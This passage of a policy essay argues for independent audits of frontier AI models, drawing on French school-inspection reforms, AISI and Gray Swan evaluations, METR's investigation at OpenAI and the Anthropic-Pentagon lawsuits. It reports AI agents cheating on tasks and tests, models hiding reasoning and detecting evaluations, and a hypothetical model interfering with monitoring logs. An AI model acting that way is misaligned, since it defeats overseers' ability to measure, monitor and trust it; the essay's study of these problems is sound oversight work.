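| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, whose title refers to the model's fastest run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy network had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the easier network AISI used in April. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the easier network, did so in only 3 of 10 attempts, by AISI's count. However, Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so a company that watches its network closely might be harder to break into.

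The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, roughly speaking, attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI wrote the definition, but outsiders designed the test and published the result. Since OpenAI had already rated its models severely, the institute did not have to contradict a company whose cooperation it needs. A finding that the developer denied would better test the institute's independence.

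The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it a few days later, and the results became public on 1 December. The Zero Energy test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. An AI auditor may need a harder test every few months, whereas French inspectors could use the 1882 syllabus for years.

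### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). To change this, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and has 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It presumably reaches most models through the public interface, which would make this the least dependent on developers of the three examinations.

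*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

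Google's newer models did much better, at 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. One developer's models can therefore differ almost as much as the best and worst developers do, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about the company's next one.

The institute's results look less flattering to OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests came from those two companies. The two sets of results are compatible, because the institute used older models and different tasks, and a model that cheats in 1 run out of 100 still counts as cheating. But an auditor who sees only the final scores may mistake cheating for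 skill, so even a simple capability test requires someone to read the transcripts.

An auditor that doesn't depend on the developer can still have a conflict of interest. Gray Swan sells AI security, and the tracker's changelog lists results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of the company's own product line, so it appears to be grading some of its own work. The changelog also mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, presumably for some contribution to it. Neither fact makes the results wrong.

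### Visible reasoning is becoming less useful

Reading a model's reasoning gives auditors a lot of information for little effort, but this may change. The institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

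凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the December findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests managed more than about 6 minutes' worth. Newer models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though this is still difficult for them over very long texts. The report doesn't measure how often models do so unprompted.

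Models also detect when someone is testing them. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. French teachers and pupils presumably behaved better when the inspector came, but he could look through months of exercise books to see what they did on other days. The nearest equivalent for an AI auditor is the developer's record of real use, which is much harder to get than a test account.

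The developers broadly agree with the institute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models (models that have completed only the first and largest stage of training) reason better without writing anything down. It concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it called its measures imperfect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

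If this continues, auditors will have to rely more on the model's internal activity and company records, which developers control most tightly. The objection to excluding developers may therefore get stronger, at least on access.

### Access

Outsiders can't buy access to the weights or internal records of a leading closed model, but a law can require the developer to provide it. The European Commission can already demand access to a model. If METR's investigators had held a similar right to see transcripts and training records and to interview staff, they would have had much less reason to worry about whether companies would invite outsiders back.

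A legal right to inspect a model is of little use if the developer hasn't kept the necessary records. Many of the transcripts from OpenAI lacked small parts of an agent's activity, often because a technical reset had wiped them. The investigators also could not question the internal model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would repeat its behaviour. A law on access would have to specify which records and models a company must keep, and for how long, much as the French law of 1882 required private schools to keep attendance registers.

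Laws are less effective at making developers cooperate willingly. A company that resented its auditors could hand over a million files without explaining how they fit together. Even with help from OpenAI's researchers, METR's staff misunderstood one term in the agents' messages for weeks. They thought it referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

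Outsiders need even more help from the developer to explain why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The developer's staff would have to cooperate throughout, and a law could require this cooperation and penalise stalling.

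### Expertise

Outsiders have more expertise than the objection suggests. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. METR needed only three people for its investigation, though few others could have done it.

Many of these people have worked for both AI developers and outside evaluators. When *Chain of Thought Monitorability* first appeared, Tomek Korbak worked at the institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, another evaluator. Both later moved to OpenAI, which dismissed them in the dispute over METR. Elizabeth Barnes, who also co-wrote the paper, had founded METR after working at OpenAI. Little public data exists on how many people make such moves or how their pay changes, but a nonprofit or a government office can't offer shares in an AI company, which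 may be worth far more than a salary.

The movement of staff between AI developers and evaluators is useful because former developers know where to look, but it gives evaluators a reason not to offend a future employer. The cooling-off period in *Frontier AI Auditing* would reduce that risk. It would also temporarily keep good people out of a small field, so governments would probably also have to raise auditors' pay. France took decades to build its corps of inspectors.

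Some kinds of expertise are cheaper. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the institute, members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave, without knowing which model they were attacking. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The prizes came to $171,800, or about ten cents an attempt. Crowds like this are good at finding weaknesses, but they can't interpret a company's training records.

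With enough money and time, outsiders can buy most of the general expertise they need, but only a company's own staff know how it built a particular model. The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR's team in some depth supplied this kind of knowledge by answering questions.

### Computing power

Running tests is cheap by industry standards. At the median costs, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would have come to about $7,000, much less than the salaries of the people who spent five months building it.

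Analysing a large incident costs more. The $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave METR equals 4 per cent of the yearly budget of CAISSI, the American government's testing centre. OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could work, first to 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute and later to 400 million. If the lower limit had stayed in place, they would have analysed less of the evidence in the same six days.

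A government could pay for this work, or charge developers a fee and let the auditor spend the money. Auditors would still need the developer's machines for two jobs: studying a secret model's weights, which would probably have to be done on the company's premises to prevent theft, and repeating the training of a frontier model, which no auditor could afford to do itself. But a law can require a company to set aside computing time for the auditor to use as it chooses, just as it can require a factory to admit an inspector.

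### Tools, including the developer's own models

Outsiders already build many of their own tools, such as Zero Energy and Gray Swan's benchmarks. The institute has also begun publishing parts of its evaluation software, which smaller auditors can use.

Reading the results is harder, because there is too much text for people to get through. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to go through the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

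It made mistakes. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described a deceptive act too mildly. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also thought people could not have done the same work in the time available.

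American government evaluators had a similar experience with a tool that searches transcripts for cheating. According to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating the tool reported, but it may have missed others. This kind of review catches false alarms much more easily than missed cases.

An auditor could use a competitor's model instead, but that would mean sending one company's secrets to another. A model with published weights would avoid this, because the auditor could run it privately. But such models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's test, which counts against using them for audits. For now it may be safest to have two unrelated models read the same transcripts and have people check the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. That would cost more, but it would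 not require the developer's approval.

### Cooperation or a vote

Outside inspectors need the developer's cooperation most for access, and the law can compel most of that cooperation. Computing power and tools mainly require money. Opening its records or lending its machines doesn't entitle a developer to help decide the verdict, any more than unlocking the classroom entitled a French headmaster to do so.

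Expertise comes closest to justifying a vote for developers. An audit body without a developer's current staff would be guessing if nobody else could judge the evidence and the staff could not explain it. But METR's team reached detailed conclusions in six days by reading transcripts and asking questions, and the institute found out what two models could do without giving OpenAI any say in the result.

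American air crash investigations already use a manufacturer's knowledge without giving the manufacturer a vote. The National Transportation Safety Board lets the manufacturer join an investigation and supply engineers, who help establish the facts and can propose findings. The board's staff then analyse the evidence, and only board members vote on the probable cause.

Models might eventually become so opaque that outsiders cannot check the developer's explanations of them. Giving the developer a vote on the audit would not help, because the other auditors would still be taking its word. They would do better to report that they could not verify the model's safety, which would give the developer a reason to make its next model easier to inspect.

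## Which roles in an audit should a developer be barred from?

Someone who wanted to use 1882 as a precedent for keeping AI developers out of audits could argue as follows:

1. A party with a stake in the verdict and power over the inspector distorts the inspection.
2. Without that party, inspectors can still learn enough to judge well.
3. A competent overseer with less at stake is available.
4. Therefore the law should bar that party from the inspection.

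The French reform supports the premise about knowledge fairly well but the other two premises poorly. The conclusion is also too broad, because an audit involves several roles. A developer should never vote on the verdict, but it may still be the best source of evidence.

### A stake, and power over the inspector

Priests had a stake in many of the schools they inspected, but they had little power over the other inspectors. The bishops had more, through their seats on the councils that appointed cantonal delegates. The evidence that such power distorts inspectors' reports comes from the Gujarat experiment, because the reform of 1882 can't show whether it did so in France.

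The premise applies only when a developer has both a stake in the audit's result and power over the auditor. A developer always has a large stake in an audit of its own model. It gains no power over the auditor by answering questions, but it has that power if it decides whether to hire the same auditor next year.

### Enough knowledge to judge

France already had enough professional inspectors to do without the priest, though it lost someone who might notice trouble months before an inspector arrived.

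Excluding developers could have a similar drawback. A company with its own people on the audit body might mention a problem early and informally, whereas one that distrusts the body will probably tell it only what the law requires. American aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect confidential safety reports. An AI regulator could likewise set up a separate office to receive early warnings and give lighter penalties to companies that promptly report their own mistakes.

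Exclusion might also lose developers' goodwill, which matters most where they give access voluntarily. But the leading companies still give Britain's AI Security Institute access to their models, even though they get no vote on its findings. They seem to care more about secrecy and useful results than about voting.

### An overseer with less at stake

The French precedent is weakest here, because the ministry that took over more of the inspection also ran most of the schools. The American government doesn't build frontier models, so it has less reason to judge them favorably. But it buys them, and in 2026 it had a serious dispute with one of its suppliers.

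The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for mass surveillance.

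On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, a threat that, as the court later pointed out, implied the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

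Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, punished it without due process, and acted arbitrarily. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, and government lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

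A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's reasons in this case also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. It was apparently the same memorandum.

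The judges disagreed about whether the unpredictability of an AI model could justify singling out Anthropic. Lin reasoned that it could not, because nobody can fully predict any AI model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested at the hearing in May that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government didn't trust were together reason enough.

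Both orders could survive because the cases involve different laws, but the courts also disagree about the Constitution. The appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded constitutional limits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

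Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the petition). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the current one a potential saboteur.

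The case shows how a customer's bargaining can get mixed up with its judgement of risk, although neither court was reviewing an audit. A government auditor might have hesitated to criticise Claude in July 2025, when the Pentagon was signing the contract, or to praise it in March 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also wrote the memorandum that justified the label. He is now a vice-chair of the task force responsible for the White House accord, which requires Anthropic to hire an outside auditor.

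A government can still be a better overseer than the developer, provided the agency in charge of audits doesn't buy models or answer to officials who do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. Its standards would need government approval. It would have several sources of funding and aim to be acceptable in several countries, so that no one government could easily capture it. But the recent dismissals at the accounting board suggest that being a nonprofit offers limited protection by itself.

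### Conflicts of interest without a test of belief

Ferry wanted priests out of school inspection partly because of their beliefs. A conflict-of-interest rule for AI audits can apply regardless of belief. It would bar a developer's employee who thinks AI is very dangerous, and admit an AI enthusiast who holds no shares in the company and has no contracts or job offers from it.

This also makes the rule easier to defend in court. Lin's ruling rested on the government's hostility to Anthropic's opinions, and a law that excluded a company from public work because of its views on regulation would invite the same challenge. The rule proposed here would bar every developer from judging its own model, whatever the developer's views.

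Even so, a conflict of interest doesn't justify barring a developer from every part of an audit. A ban makes sense when a role would give the developer power over the verdict and the auditor has another way to get what the developer contributes.

### Voting on the verdict

People who build frontier models can spot a bad explanation quickly, and companies may accept a verdict more readily if their own people helped reach it. Regulated groups have held some of the votes before, as public teachers did on the departmental council of 1886 and accountants did on the American accounting board.

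But those members oversee a whole profession. An elected teacher would seldom have had to judge his own school, whereas a developer on the panel auditing its own model would always be judging itself. The precedents support, at most, giving industry a minority of seats on a body that makes general rules. In an individual audit, the developer's engineers can point out mistakes just as well without a vote.

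Rival developers shouldn't vote either. A rival gains if a competitor's launch is delayed, and it would learn a good deal about the competitor's methods from the audit. It might equally be too lenient, since it will soon be audited itself and would want the same leniency in return. A panel with several rivals might have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

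A company has some good reasons to want to choose its auditor. It hands over secrets worth billions of dollars, and it knows which firms understand its systems and which are careless with security. A regulator might pick a firm that spends half the audit learning the basics.

The Gujarat results are strong evidence against letting a developer choose its auditor. A regulator could address the developer's legitimate worries by letting it object to an auditor on stated grounds, such as shares in a rival or a past leak, and then deciding whether to uphold the objection. The English archbishops' veto was different because nobody could overrule it.

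Payment is easier to settle. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives very uncertain estimates that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Frontier developers can easily afford this, so they should pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which then pays the auditor. The proposals would go some way towards this by stopping fees from depending on the result and requiring someone other than the developer to pay for the two most demanding kinds of audit.

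A common fund also helps when an auditor has only a few clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each.

### Writing the standard

Outsiders who write a standard without developers may require something nobody can measure, or finish it after the models have changed. Developers know which tests are feasible and which risks are new, but they also know which tests their models already pass and will be tempted to recommend those. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House accord as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

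The answer may be to divide the work. A public body would set the broad goals, such as how much help a model may give to someone planning a cyberattack, after inviting comments from the public, including developers. Auditors would then choose the measurements and keep the test questions secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies should promise not to look at the questions, or train on them, without the auditor's consent. A company could still be held to its own published promises where the official standard was weaker.

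Public comment would also make it easier to notice when large developers were asking for rules that only they could afford to follow.

### Supplying access and explanations

Here the developer should have a duty to take part. Its main objection is security, because each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Auditors can address much of this concern by working on the company's premises or on locked-down devices, with penalties for disclosure.

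Whoever selects the evidence also influences the verdict, so the auditor should draw the sample, as METR's investigators did for one of their checks at OpenAI. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* would have the auditor reach an unfavourable conclusion, which is established practice in financial auditing. This may work better than a fine, because the company can't pay to remove the conclusion.

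Auditors should test the developer's explanations. If the developer attributes a strange result to a safety filter, for example, the auditor can switch the filter off and see whether the result changes.

### Commenting on drafts

Auditors make mistakes, as METR's staff did at OpenAI, and the developer is likely to spot them first. But a company that sees a draft may press for gentler wording, or send so many comments that the report comes out after the model has launched.

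The developer should get one fixed period to comment in writing, and the auditor should decide what to change. The final report should include any serious objection the developer still has, with the auditor's reply, so that readers can judge both. The developer could propose cuts to protect secrets, but an arbitrator should settle disputes about them. OpenAI should not have been the one to limit quotations in METR's report, though the limit itself may have been reasonable.

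### Appealing

A mistaken finding could keep a useful model off the market and cost its developer a lot of money. The Anthropic case is also a reminder that an official may hold a grudge, so a developer needs a way to appeal to people outside the agency. But a rich company could wear down a small regulator by appealing every decision.

The *Loi du 30 octobre 1886 sur l'organisation de l'enseignement primaire* removed the advantage of delay. A teacher banned by the council stayed banned while he appealed. If someone objected to a new private school, the council had to hear both sides and decide within a month, and the school could not open until any appeal was over (article 39).

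The appeal was the weak point because it went to the national council's next session, which could be months away. That is a long time for an AI model, so an appeal body would need to rule within a few weeks.

### Former staff

The French rules distinguished current teachers from former ones. Working schoolteachers could not serve as cantonal delegates, but article 10 of the Goblet law set no waiting period for the many former teachers who became primary inspectors.

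A permanent ban on hiring developers' former employees as auditors would be simple to enforce, and would stop people from taking an audit job briefly between two jobs in the industry. But it would exclude many of the best candidates in a very small field.

A waiting period lets loyalties and grudges fade, and someone who has been away for two years still understands how developers train models. But their knowledge of a particular company's systems, which was part of the reason to hire them, will be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that where a long wait would exclude too many people, someone who has recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor with no such ties. The subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor is in charge only in name, so the proposals suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their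 findings.

A former employee who keeps shares in the company has the same financial stake two years after leaving as on the day they left, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. The proposals would forbid lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Former employees of a developer should probably wait about two years before leading an audit of it. They could audit other developers immediately if they hold no shares in those companies or in their former employer. Anyone who leads an audit of a developer should wait just as long before going to work there. Few people could afford two years without work in their field, so the audit fund might have to pay them for part of that time.

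### An imagined audit board

The rules of 1886 can be adapted into a board that audits one new model.

| Rule in the Goblet law | Rule for the imagined board |
|---|---|
| The departmental council had 14 members, including four serving or retired public teachers | The board has nine: a chair, four people elected by the legislature, two academics and two experienced auditors. None works for a developer or owns shares in one |
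| Outside experts could advise the council but not vote | The developer's engineers and other companies' experts can advise but not vote |
| Public teachers on the council could not inspect private schools | No developer's staff can test a competitor's model |
| The academy inspector could bring a case against a private teacher and then help to judge it | The auditor presents the findings but has no vote |
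| A private school could open a month after giving notice if nobody objected | A developer gives three months' notice of a release |
| Two private teachers joined the council for disputes and disciplinary cases about private schools | Two industry members join a separate panel of five, only for appeals against penalties |

Suppose a company called Halden gives notice of a new model. The board draws an auditor at random from those without a conflict of interest, and Halden pays the fixed fee into the fund. Under one standard, a model may interfere with the monitoring of its work in no more than 5 per cent of test runs. The auditor sets the model 40 tasks and finds that the activity log stopped early in six of them, or 15 per cent.

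In its comments on the draft, Halden blames a technical reset for four of the six cases and says that in the other two the model was only freeing up disk space. Its engineers produce records that prove a reset in two cases, and the auditor removes those from the count. Halden kept no records for the other two claimed resets, so the auditor counts them against the company. The disk-space cases also stay in the count because the standard covers interference for any reason, but the auditor includes Halden's objection in the report.

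That leaves four cases in 40, or 10 per cent, and the model fails. If Halden had kept the missing records and they had shown resets, the count would have been two, or exactly 5 per cent, and the model would have passed.

At the hearing, a Halden engineer complains that 40 runs are too few, and an expert from a rival company agrees. The board doesn't have to trust either of them because it can check the arithmetic. A model with a long-run interference rate of exactly 5 per cent would produce four or more cases in about 14 per cent of such tests. The board therefore orders 400 new runs by a second auditor, with complete records. These produce 31 cases, or nearly 8 per cent. A model at the 5 per cent limit would do that badly only about 1 per cent of the time. The board votes seven to two that the model does not meet the standard, and Halden has to fix it before release.

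The board also fines Halden for failing to keep the records. Halden appeals to a panel of five public members who took no part in the first decision and two industry members elected by other developers. The industry members know how often resets wipe logs and whether a careful company would have had a backup. They persuade the panel that the loss of the records was an ordinary accident, and it halves the fine. They needed the support of at least two public members to change the result. If Halden had appealed against the finding about its model, the five public members would have decided alone.

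This board would still have weaknesses. The legislature might elect party loyalists, and a random draw offers little protection if only three auditors are qualified. If the army badly wanted Halden's model, ministers might pressure the chair. Three months is also a long wait if a foreign competitor faces no audit, and Halden would certainly raise that with the legislature.
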